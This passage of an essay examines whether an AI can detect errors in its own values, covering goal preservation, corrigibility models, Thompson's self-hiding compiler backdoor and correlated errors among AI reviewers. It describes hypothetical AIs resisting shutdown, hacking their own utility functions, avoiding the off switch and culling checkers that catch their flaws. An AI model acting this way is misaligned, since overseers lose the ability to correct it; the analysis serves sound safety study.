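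In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best result from ten runs of the procedure matches each new end with the same old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other place, as one would hope.

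De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, covers only models of this type, and would take too much computation for large ones.

### A bad translation that passes its own test

De Blanc's figures show how a translation can go wrong unnoticed. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand at the third place from the left, because its designers knew of a charging socket there. The same map would then give the five places utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to the fourth place and stop one step past the socket.

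If the agent now uses the translated utility function to check whether it is in the best place, it will conclude that it is. If it translated the old third place into the new ontology and back, it would get the old third place again about 86% of the time, which looks reassuring. Its predictions about the corridor are all correct. But neither model includes the socket, so a procedure that uses only the structure of the models could have found the right place only by luck.

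A better check would be for the agent to store pictures of situations before the change, along with how good it judged each one to be, and then see whether the new utility function gives them similar values. One picture of the socket would have been enough. But this works only for situations that the old ontology could describe, and new concepts are valuable largely because they reveal new options.

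Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans whose purpose is to do what ants want. In one of his stories, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that the ants would probably like some of them to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The ants can't understand the question. The humans argue about the right interpretation, but all their arguments use human concepts. Conitzer doubts that the question of what the ants would want has a meaningful answer.

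The ants can't object, but an agent that changes its own ontology might keep a working copy of its earlier self and ask whether it objects. The copy would judge the corridor well but would be a poor judge of anything it had no concepts for.

### Do people keep their values?

One might reply that people go through such changes all the time and hardly notice. First-year physics students learn that a table is mostly empty space, and later that its particles have no definite positions, but they still like the same music and love the same people. If humans manage this without a procedure, a superintelligence should manage it easily.

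The reply is right about many goals. The students never defined music or their friends in terms of particles, so the new physics doesn't affect either. An agent whose goals concerned everyday objects, and which kept its everyday concepts alongside its physics, would be protected in the same way. De Blanc's problem is most serious for goals written in terms of one particular theory.

People change their goals when a new ontology has no place for something they cared about. Suppose a widower pays a priest every year to say masses for his wife's soul, and then stops believing in souls. He might give the money to a cause she supported, because he decides that the point was always to honour her. He might instead spend it on their children or a holiday, because the masses were meant to help her and nothing can help her now. Each choice continues something in the old goal, and he will use his current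 beliefs to judge which is most faithful to it. He could ask his sister what he used to say about the masses, but if she still believes in souls, she may advise him to keep paying for them.

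## Checking values by those same values

A system that examines its values has to judge them by values it already holds. How much this limits it depends on what is wrong. Its behaviour may depart from its goals, its goals may conflict with one another, or its goals may be coherent but not the ones its makers intended.

A system makes an ordinary error when its behaviour departs from its own goals. A man who wants to save money but still pays for a gym he never visits will notice the charge when he reads his bank statement, and he will want to cancel his membership. A system can likewise compare what it did with what would have served its goals better, and those goals give it a reason to change its behaviour.

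### Goals that conflict

A system can also notice conflicts among its goals without outside help. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each move costs $100, after three moves this person is back in the starting city and $300 poorer, although every move looked like an improvement. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such cycles and remove them if that doesn't take too many resources. Competitors, by contrast, would put pressure only on the weaknesses they had learned to exploit.

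The traveller can notice the cycle without knowing how to break it. Reversing any one of the three preferences gives a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different city first. The traveller might give up the preference for Chicago over Memphis because it is the weakest. But that choice depends on how strong the traveller's preferences already are, and another traveller with the same cycle could give up a different one.

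People who are torn between revenge and reconciliation often choose reconciliation as they grow wiser. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI may not have this conflict. If it is torn between two drives that no human has, it will use its other drives to resolve the conflict, and those may be just as strange. An AI that began with something like human curiosity might decide to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what each piece of information is worth, which would make its goals tidier but leave it with less in common with the people who built it.

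### Goals that nobody intended

A system with coherent goals that its makers did not intend may know exactly what they wanted and still see no error in those goals. Similarly, a woman may know that her parents raised her to take over the farm and see nothing wrong with wanting to be a dentist, since their plan explains her upbringing but doesn't oblige her to adopt it.

Suppose the makers of an AI wanted it to keep patients healthy, but it came to value high scores on a health questionnaire instead. It could describe their aim accurately, predict their dismay and explain how its training had gone wrong. If it then asked whether it should change, it would judge the change by its effect on the scores.

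The website argues that an AI will fix whatever it regards as a flaw, and the same argument applies to what the AI wants to want. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either. The website compares some changes to an AI's desires to drug addiction, which a person enters through foolishness or error and then no longer wants to leave. It also doubts that people could trick an AI into improving itself by making it believe that it already wanted a wonderful future, because rebuilding alien goals into humane ones is so difficult that an AI able to do it would probably notice the trick.

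### Why agents protect their goals

Most systems might resist any change to their goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, because a future version with a different function would work towards something else. If somebody made an agent that loved books want to burn them, its later actions would be terrible by its original standards. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot that wants to play chess. It would resist a change that made it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

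According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), Omohundro's argument requires the agent to foresee what changing itself would do and to judge the future by its current utility function. The paper describes a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, the AI can replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score.

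Suppose the AI expects to win 60 of its next 100 games, and its current function gives one point for each win. If it types the command that replaces this function and stops playing, it will win none. That future is worth zero points under the current function but 100 under the new one. An AI that judges the future by its current function will therefore keep playing. One that judges the future by whatever function it will have by then will type the command, and afterwards it will give itself full marks in every audit.

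Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of the first sort will leave its goals essentially alone even if it can change anything about itself at any moment. They call the ability to self-modify harmless for such an agent, meaning that the agent won't abandon its original goal. If that goal was a mistake, the agent will keep it for the same reason.

There are exceptions in which an agent would change its goals. Omohundro mentions an agent that adopts a costly desire for revenge to deter attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a defeated one might prefer altered goals to destruction. But in all these cases the agent changes its goals because the change serves the goals it already has, not because it has learned that they were wrong.

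Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality, which means taking the necessary means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. If she doesn't press it, she spends the first day painting, as her goal requires, and by the second day she no longer has the goal. She therefore never neglects a goal while she has it.

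A critic argued in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one. This seems right if she wants a blue wall, but it would be wrong if she only wanted to paint for as long as she felt like it. One of the paper's authors accepts in the same discussion that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons, such as being built to judge the future by its present values. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that instrumental rationality creates some bias towards preserving desires, even if the desires are picked at random.

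The dispute matters more for how stable an AI's goals would be than for how good they would become. If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent can drop either a good goal or a bad one without being irrational.

### Whether intelligence brings better values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could, in theory, pursue almost any goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis on the grounds that it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Decision theory also assumes such a separation, because it represents an agent's knowledge and preferences with independent variables.

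Knowledge and values may not be separate in real minds, so learning may change what a mind values, though not necessarily for the better. Someone who studies chess for years may come to care about elegant endgames without becoming any kinder.

Moral realists have a more definite reason for hope, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A superintelligence might therefore discover moral truths as it discovers other truths. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers this a possible but not certain way for an AI to come to share human values.

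Discovering moral truths could correct a system's values only if moral realism is true and the system can find those truths. Great skill at science might not be enough, because experiments eventually expose a wrong theory in physics, and it is unclear what test would expose a wrong moral theory. The discovery must then change what the system wants, and it may not, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Finally, the makers will get the values they intended only if those values are close to the true ones.

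*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) makes an argument that doesn't depend on moral facts of this kind. It begins with how hard it is to state a goal. A company that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have to say whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether a clip counts if nobody can ever use it because all the paper and people have been turned into clips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal, the one it pursues as an end in itself.

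Learning requires a standard, though, and this leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI revises its final goal to meet some deeper standard, meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If there is no deeper standard, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen answers that coherence can serve as the standard. It is too formal to be a goal itself, but it rules out some goals, such as one that both demands and forbids very small paperclips.

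An agent also has to be coherent over time. Petersen uses Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays but minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will cancel in horror on the day, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent expects its future selves to cooperate with its plans.

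Petersen argues that software has no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant, because a program can easily split or copy itself. An AI that aims its successors at its own goals must see that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs. It would therefore work out why the designers wanted paperclips, and make useful ones. The designers' goals aren't sharply separate from other people's either, so the AI would end up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

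The weakest step in the argument is the one from successors to predecessors. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because they will then help achieve them. Adopting its predecessors' goals doesn't help achieve its own, unless it already has those goals. The dentist can hope that her daughter takes over the practice without feeling that she herself should have taken over the farm. Two things can also differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do.

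Petersen concedes that the argument wouldn't apply to an AI with a goal simple enough to program directly, because it would have nothing to learn. He also accepts that coherence alone may not make an agent ethical, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

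### Making a system unsure of its values

Petersen's starting point is more secure than his conclusion. If nobody can write the goal down, the makers could design the system to learn what people want and to allow for its own uncertainty as it learns. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley has developed this idea through assistance games, in which an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences and has to infer them from what the human does.

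*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door. A robot with a fixed goal would try to get past her, but a robot in an assistance game is uncertain about what she wants, so it would infer that she doesn't want the children to go. If she reached for its off switch, it would treat that as evidence of her wishes too. This uncertainty turns a fault in the robot's values into a false belief about the mother, which evidence can correct.

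The evidence helps only if the robot's uncertainty covers the mistake its programmers actually made. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a small model. A number θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The system can take a safe action, which is worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is worth

2 − 52θ.

The risky action is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends an action, and the system decides what to do. A working system infers θ from the recommendation and does what the human recommended.

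But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both greater than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. If the human always recommends the better action, the results are as follows.

| System | θ | Probability | Worth to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 45% | 2 |
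| Working | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | −50 |

The average is −1.05, and no other strategy can make it positive, so the human would do better not to use the system. Even if the human got 2 in every case but the last, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50, or −0.6.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has started on the risky course. This doesn't help, because the faulty system expects 2 or 54 from carrying on.

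The faulty system considers the human's advice, and it assumes that people nearly always recommend the best action and occasionally pick one at random. Its own reward function ranks the risky action best whether θ is 0 or 1, so the system has to treat a recommendation of the safe action as a random choice, even though that recommendation should have revealed the error.

The outcome would change if the system allowed for the error. Suppose it gave the correct reward function a probability of only 10% and thought that the human picked at random 1% of the time. A single recommendation of the safe action would then raise that 10% to about 92%, and the system would take the safe action. In Carey's model, the system gives the correct function zero probability, like the reasoner who never considered that a coin might be fair.

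Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the system to shut down when told to. The human first recommends the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the system doesn't take it. A working system then produces 1 and a faulty one produces 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the point at which the human could give the order if it can, which makes the average negative again. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. With a large reward, even a working system shuts down when it should be doing something useful. If the reward only makes up for what the system loses by stopping, a tiny advantage in avoiding the shutdown button can still lead the system to avoid it.

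Another safeguard is to test the system's model of the human before trusting it. In a proposal that Carey examines, the system follows instructions for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. Suppose it represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. Each time the human chooses the good action, the choice matches the system's prediction, so the system passes the test perfectly and then performs the bad action for as long as it runs. If the good action was shutting down, the human can never turn the system off by telling it to shut down.

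### When the system has learned all it can

Better programmers might avoid a sign error, but the problem of fully updated deference would remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem as an objection to assistance games.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI with three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong ones 0, so acting on a guess is worth a third on average. Suppose also that if the AI lets people switch it off, they will achieve a result worth 0.6 by whichever theory is true. If these are its only options, the AI should let people switch it off.

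But the AI could also stay on, find out which theory is true, and act on that. If this is worth 0.95 after subtracting what is lost in finding out, it is better than being switched off. Once the AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it no longer has a reason to defer to them. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now. In the article's version, the AI asks people for their favourite colour, correctly learns that it is red, then kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

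Supporters of assistance games reply that this is not a strong objection. If the AI's theories include what people really want, and it learns correctly, then it is right to think it will serve them better by staying on. It goes wrong in the story only because none of its theories was true, and a prior that rules out the truth causes trouble in any kind of reasoning. Russell similarly thinks the objection assumes an AI that is certain of a very bad goal, which would happen only if somebody gave it a prior on which people want nothing but paperclips. He adds that if an AI's estimate were slightly wrong, and it gave people 99.9% of what a perfect one would, it would probably still do far better than their own unaided efforts.

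Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can get that close. He believes that any rule for learning values that people can currently state would, even with all the useful evidence, settle on values so far from human ones that pursuing them would destroy everything people care about. He grants that a correct rule may exist, but if the programmers left out one line of it, the AI would not let them add it later.

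The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the rule for learning values is right, or close enough. If it is, an AI that stops deferring does no great harm. If it isn't, uncertainty doesn't protect anyone for long, because the AI becomes surer of the wrong answer as it learns. Supporters are right that the fault lies in the prior or the rule, but people wanted a working off switch to guard against that sort of fault.

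It would be hard for the system to find such a fault by watching people. The article's author says he spent the day writing and rewriting it, frowning and sometimes cursing the keyboard. Depending on the rule it uses, the system might infer that he likes to write and delete things, or that he wants a good article and finds it hard to produce. Both inferences could predict the frowns equally well, so a better model of his behaviour doesn't settle which parts of it are mistakes. The system could ask him, but it would still need to know how far to trust the answer, since people are often wrong about what they want.

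### Doubts about where values came from

A system that wants exactly what its makers want it to want might still have grounds for doubt. Wei Dai, who writes on the philosophy of AI, argues that alignment with people can conflict with competence in philosophy. Philosophers have not settled what values are, or whether any are objectively correct, so a competent thinker should be uncertain. A system that takes objective morality seriously therefore can't be sure that serving humans is right, because morality might require something else.

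Training a system to be sure that it should serve humans is meant to make its values safe, but it may suppress or distort the ethical reasoning the system needs to check those values. The system might conclude that there is no objective morality because that belief fits best with its training. It might express doubt about values in general but never apply that doubt to its own, or it might hide its doubts.

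Dai presents this as a recent thought that he is still unsure about. The conflict may be avoidable. Developers could have one system study philosophy without acting on its conclusions, and another carry out instructions without studying philosophy. Even in a single mind, doubt about ethics doesn't have to lead to disobedience. A nurse can wonder whether morality is objective and still follow the rules on consent, partly because she knows her own theories may be wrong.

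A system can also agree with its makers and still have the wrong values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the correct goal for an AI from the one its makers intend and the one they actually specify. Comparing the specified goal with the intended one could reveal a sign error, but not that the makers wanted the wrong thing.

The origin of human values is one reason to think they might be flawed. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might happen to be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to human values. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped people to reproduce, such as loyalty to their own group, and would have done so whether or not those attitudes were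 morally correct. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, but they think anyone choosing values for an AI has to take them into account.

An AI could use the same reasoning on itself, and it might have better records of its training than people have of their evolution. It might find, for example, that it considers flattery kind only because the people who rated its answers enjoyed it. That discovery could make the AI less confident that flattery is kind. But as with the baobabs, the origin of the belief doesn't show that the belief is false or what should replace it. And if the AI's whole training had nothing to do with moral truth, the AI would have the same reason to distrust whatever judgment it used to choose a replacement.

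An AI can also take this reasoning too far. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject bias towards one's own species because it comes from tribal instincts. It might then reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. Trying to keep such arguments from the AI probably wouldn't work, because their premises appear throughout its training material. If it noticed that something was missing, it might even infer that its developers had hidden an argument because the argument was good enough to change its values.

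### What would count as a moral error

Whether a system could detect a moral error depends partly on whether there are moral facts, and on what they are like.

If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a system's values could be wrong even if everyone, including its makers, approved of them. To detect this, the system would need a check whose result depended on those facts. Its own sense of right and wrong would be such a check only if the facts had somehow influenced it, and training that rewarded something else gives no reason to expect that. The system can find by argument that two of its convictions can't both be true, but not always which one to give up. Agreement among minds that had started with very different values would be better evidence, provided they hadn't simply learned from the same books.

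Other philosophers think that moral facts depend on attitudes. Dale and Saad describe a simple version, in which the facts are whatever a certain process of reflection would settle on if it started from the moral attitudes of actual people and had full information. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong would be mistaken if the process would discard that belief. A superintelligence could be very good at finding errors of this kind, because it would only have to work out what the process would settle on.

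The answer then depends on whose attitudes the process starts from. If it starts from the system's own, a coherent Caligula might reflect for as long as he liked and still love suffering, in which case he has made no error. If it starts from human attitudes, he is mistaken. He could learn by studying humans that he fails to meet their standard, but he would have no wish to meet it.

If there are no moral facts of either kind, Caligula has no moral error to find. The people who made him could still see that he wasn't what they had meant to build, and his victims would have strong reasons to stop him.

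## Obtaining a check that does not share the flaw

A checker can differ from a system in its values, origins, methods or evidence. Caligula's victims can see what is wrong with him because they don't judge him by his own values. A shopkeeper who may have miscounted the day's takings could ask her sister to count them, or she could weigh the coins or look at the receipts herself. She could also ask her landlord to count them, since he gets a share of the takings and so wants to find any money she missed.

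A difference of this kind helps only if the flaw lies in what differs. Weighing the coins would reveal a miscount, but not forged coins of the right weight.

### A compiler that hides its own fault

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, the string of numbers that a computer runs. A compiler is a program too, and people often use it to compile its own next version. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how this lets a fault survive without appearing in the source code.

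1. He added code to a compiler that recognized the login program of the Unix operating system and altered it to accept a password he had chosen, as well as the real one.
2. He added more code that recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the new version.
3. He compiled this source, installed the resulting executable, and deleted both additions from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another faulty compiler. Reading every line of the source would not reveal the fault.

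Thompson also gives a harmless example of the same effect. He wanted the compiler to understand "\v" as a vertical tab, character code 11. He wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiled it, and then replaced the 11 with "\v". The source now defined "\v" as "\v", and the number 11 remained only in the executable, which copied it into each new version it compiled.

Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to take a copy of the faulty compiler. According to Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A bug in the code Thompson had added made that code one byte longer each time it copied itself. The group eventually broke the self-copying code and got a clean compiler, though Thompson isn't sure they ever realized what had happened. Cox ran a corrected version of the code, which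 settled at a constant size, so a group that received that version would not have had continued growth as a clue.

### Compiling the source twice

In 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect the fault. Wheeler (2010) worked it out in detail in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method requires a second compiler, T, to check the suspect compiler, A.

1. Compile A's source code with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A. The corrected version of Thompson's compiler passes this test, as an honest compiler would. The purpose is to make sure that compiling the same source always gives the same result.
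2. Compile A's source code with T, and call the result B.
3. Compile A's source code again, this time with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B and A will usually look completely different, because different compilers produced them. But if A's source code describes A accurately, both follow the same rules for translating a program, so they should produce identical output from the same input. C is B's translation of A's source code, and A is A's own translation of it, so C and A should match exactly.

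If A contains Thompson's additions, C will lack them, because A took no part in producing C. The comparison will then fail.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) formally proves that the method works under its stated assumptions. It also demonstrates the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, which is large and widely used.

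The second compiler, T, must not contain anything that reacts to A's source code in the same way as A's hidden additions. T can be slow, and can even contain malicious code, provided that code doesn't affect this job. Ideally, T has different authors from A, and A has never compiled any version of it, because A could have inserted its additions there.

A compiler much older than A is a good choice, since an attacker would have had to prepare it for a program that didn't yet exist. But Wheeler warns that an old version downloaded today may not be the original, and he prefers protected copies of the original discs. The operating system and processor should differ too, because an attacker could hide the additions there instead.

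Tests of GNU Mes, a free compiler, show how easily checks can have too much in common. Its developers compiled it on three versions of Linux, using three versions of GCC, and got identical results. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three set-ups shared so much software. The developers later repeated the test with a different compiler.

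The two compilers have to share A's source code, so the method can't find a mistake in that code. A pass means only that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source.

The checker can be far simpler than the thing it checks. Cox points out that T could be a small, very slow compiler written for this one purpose, which would make it easier to verify. People might therefore be able to check a superintelligence's compiler with one they had written and understood themselves. But the method depends on having source code that determines exactly what the executable should be, and nobody has a comparable text from which to derive the right prior or the right values.

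### How independent separate designs are

Two compilers are unlikely to contain the same hidden password by accident. They are more likely to share ordinary mistakes, because some parts of a problem are easier to get wrong than others, and people working separately may go wrong in the same places.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

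Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation for this kind of result in 1985. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance that they fail together is therefore the average of θ², and

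average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. If it is zero, every input is equally difficult and failures are independent. Otherwise, programs fail together more often than independence would predict, even if the teams never communicated.

Suppose no program fails on 900 of 1,000 inputs, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the 100 hard inputs that remain. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs on average. Two programs both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or 0.1% of all inputs, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

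Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this in 1989 to teams that use different methods. The chance of a joint failure is then the average of θ₁θ₂, where θ₁ is the difficulty of an input for one method and θ₂ its difficulty for the other. If a different 100 inputs are hard for the second method, the two programs in the example never fail together. Programs written with different methods can therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which is impossible when both teams use the same method.

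A superintelligence that wants a second opinion on its own design should therefore look for a method for which different things are difficult. A separate project started from scratch could still produce the same mistakes if it approached the problem in the same way.

### How much AI models' errors overlap

Developers often train AI models on similar text with similar methods, so the models might make similar mistakes. The evidence on this looks contradictory, partly because researchers have measured different things.

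*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

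In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They asked models to judge whether a research report or a record of programming work met a given requirement, then compared the models' verdicts with human ones. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for programming. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the particular model than on how hard the requirement is to judge.

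These findings are compatible. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions and each gets 100 wrong. Both miss 33 of the questions, and on 20 of those they choose the same wrong answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 20/33 | 61% |
| Shared errors as a share of all questions that either got wrong | 33/167 | 20% |
| Shared successes as a share of all questions that either got right | 833/967 | 86% |
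| Share of one model's errors that the other also makes | 33/100 | 33% |

The last row matters most for checking. If the errors were independent, the second model would go wrong on only 10 of the first model's 100 errors, but here it goes wrong on 33. So a 20% overlap can mean three times as many joint failures as independent errors would produce. Peng and colleagues don't say how they calculated their overlap or how much they would expect by chance, so their low figures don't show that the judges' errors are nearly independent.

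Song measured the overlap between the errors that reviewers found, which is closer to the third row. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were planted in each. Two reviews of the same work shared 52–62% of their findings when one model did both in separate sessions, and 37–46% when different models did them.

In one of Song's comparisons, Claude, working in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54.

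One review by each model still found more errors than two reviews by Claude, 85 compared with 64. But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song could compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on 145 errors. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The counts also came from a program whose matches nobody checked by hand.

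Adding many more models may not help much. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* cites a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges were only about as useful as two independent ones. A second model is a useful check, but it misses many of the same errors as the first.

### Finding a fault that nobody has named

An AI system that corrects a list of failures found by someone else has shown that it can repair them, but not that it would have noticed them itself. Similarly, a builder who fixes ten defects on a householder's list has not shown that he would have spotted them without it.

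Both studies above tested GPT-5.4. Peng and colleagues gave it one requirement at a time and asked whether the work met that requirement. Its accuracy was 91.4% for research reports and 89.4% for programming, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Song asked it to find whatever was wrong, and it found about 40% of the planted errors in an average review. The materials and scoring differed too much for an exact comparison, but a model that answers well when asked about a particular fault may still overlook most faults when it isn't asked about them.

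Even Song's test may have been easier than a real search. According to Song's records, the model that wrote the material also planted the errors, so it could describe each one. The test therefore could not include errors that the model could not recognize.

Comparing two things that should agree can sometimes reveal a fault that nobody specified in advance. Double-compiling would expose Thompson's additions even if nobody had thought of a secret password, because any unexplained difference makes the comparison fail. Another method compiles many random programs with two compilers and looks for differences in how the compiled programs behave. Wheeler thinks this method is extremely unlikely to find Thompson's additions, because they act only when the program being compiled looks like the login program or the compiler.

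### What one dominant system could do

A system without rivals could still arrange for other minds to check it. As Bostrom suggested, it might deliberately keep some variety inside the world it controls. It could also preserve human judgment, and record what it expects before it changes itself.

A dominant system could be checked by separately developed systems with their own designers, data and methods. It would have to let them disagree without correcting them each time, or they would gradually become copies of it. Suppose it keeps ten outside checkers, and three of them can see a flaw that it can't. Each year it replaces the checker that it thinks has raised the most false alarms. It will count every correct warning about the flaw as a false alarm, so those three may well be the first it replaces.

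Older systems would be valuable as checkers for the same reason as older compilers. A checker from before a change can't have a flaw that the change introduced, although it may share earlier flaws. The system would need to protect the old version from alteration and give it enough information to understand the questions.

The check should also cover every version, not only the first and the last. Wheeler describes an attacker who adds self-copying code to the source of one version and deletes it from the next. Someone who compares only the source from before the addition and after the deletion will see nothing wrong, but the later executable still contains the code. A flaw in a system's reasoning could survive similarly if one version used the flawed reasoning to choose the next and a later audit looked only at the stated design.

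Human judgment is worth preserving as a check because people have a different origin from any AI system and can judge some results directly, such as whether they are in pain or whether somebody has broken a promise to them. They don't need to be smarter than the system to do this, just as a customer doesn't need to know how to cook to tell that the soup is cold.

People are a separate check only if their evidence and opinions don't all come from the system. Thompson also altered a program that people would have used to inspect the compiler's executable, so that it hid his additions. Wheeler therefore recommends reading the source code on a separate, trusted machine. Likewise, if people learned about a superintelligence's effects only from its summaries, their approval would add little evidence that those effects were good. And if it had educated them since childhood, they might share its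 mistakes even if their evidence were accurate.

Before a system changes how it reasons, it could write down which of its judgments it expects to change and what result would make it return to its old method. Suppose it has stored its verdicts on 500 medical cases and expects a new method to alter about ten, but the new version alters 140. Without the record, the new version might find all 140 changes reasonable and conclude that the upgrade had gone well. The record shows that the new method had an effect the earlier version did not foresee.

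The disagreement gives the system and anyone else a specific set of cases to investigate, preferably by finding out what happened to the patients. It doesn't show which verdicts are right, since the new method may have uncovered an old mistake that affected 130 cases.

The record also has to be specific. If the system predicts only that its judgments will improve, it will later judge them by its new standards and probably agree that they have. Other parties should keep copies too, so that a later version of the system can't revise the prediction to fit the result.

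### When the checker disagrees

An outside checker's warning is useful only if something happens as a result. When the system and the checker disagree, the system will normally decide which of them is wrong, using the reasoning the checker has questioned.

A superintelligence would often be right to reject a checker's warning. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms from AI reviewers to gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. In most of those 187, the reviewer wrongly claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. A superintelligence would know a great deal that its checkers didn't, so it would often receive false alarms of this kind. But the people who made Hubble's mirror also thought they had good reasons to distrust the instruments that disagreed with their best one.

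The system's response to an objection depends heavily on how likely it thought the flaw was beforehand. Suppose a checker catches 90% of flawed changes and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. Going ahead with a flawed change would lose 1,000 units of value, and giving up a sound one would lose 10. If the system initially gives the flaw a 1% chance, an objection raises this to about 15%. Going ahead then has an expected loss of 154, compared with 8.5 for giving up the change, so the system should stop.

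If the system put the chance of a flaw at one in a million, the same objection would raise it only to about one in 55,000. The expected loss from going ahead would be less than 0.02, so the system would ignore the checker. Its arithmetic would be correct in both cases. But a flawed system may underestimate its chance of being flawed, which would make it least willing to listen to the checker when it needs correction. If the flaw is in its values, it may not even count the harm as a loss.

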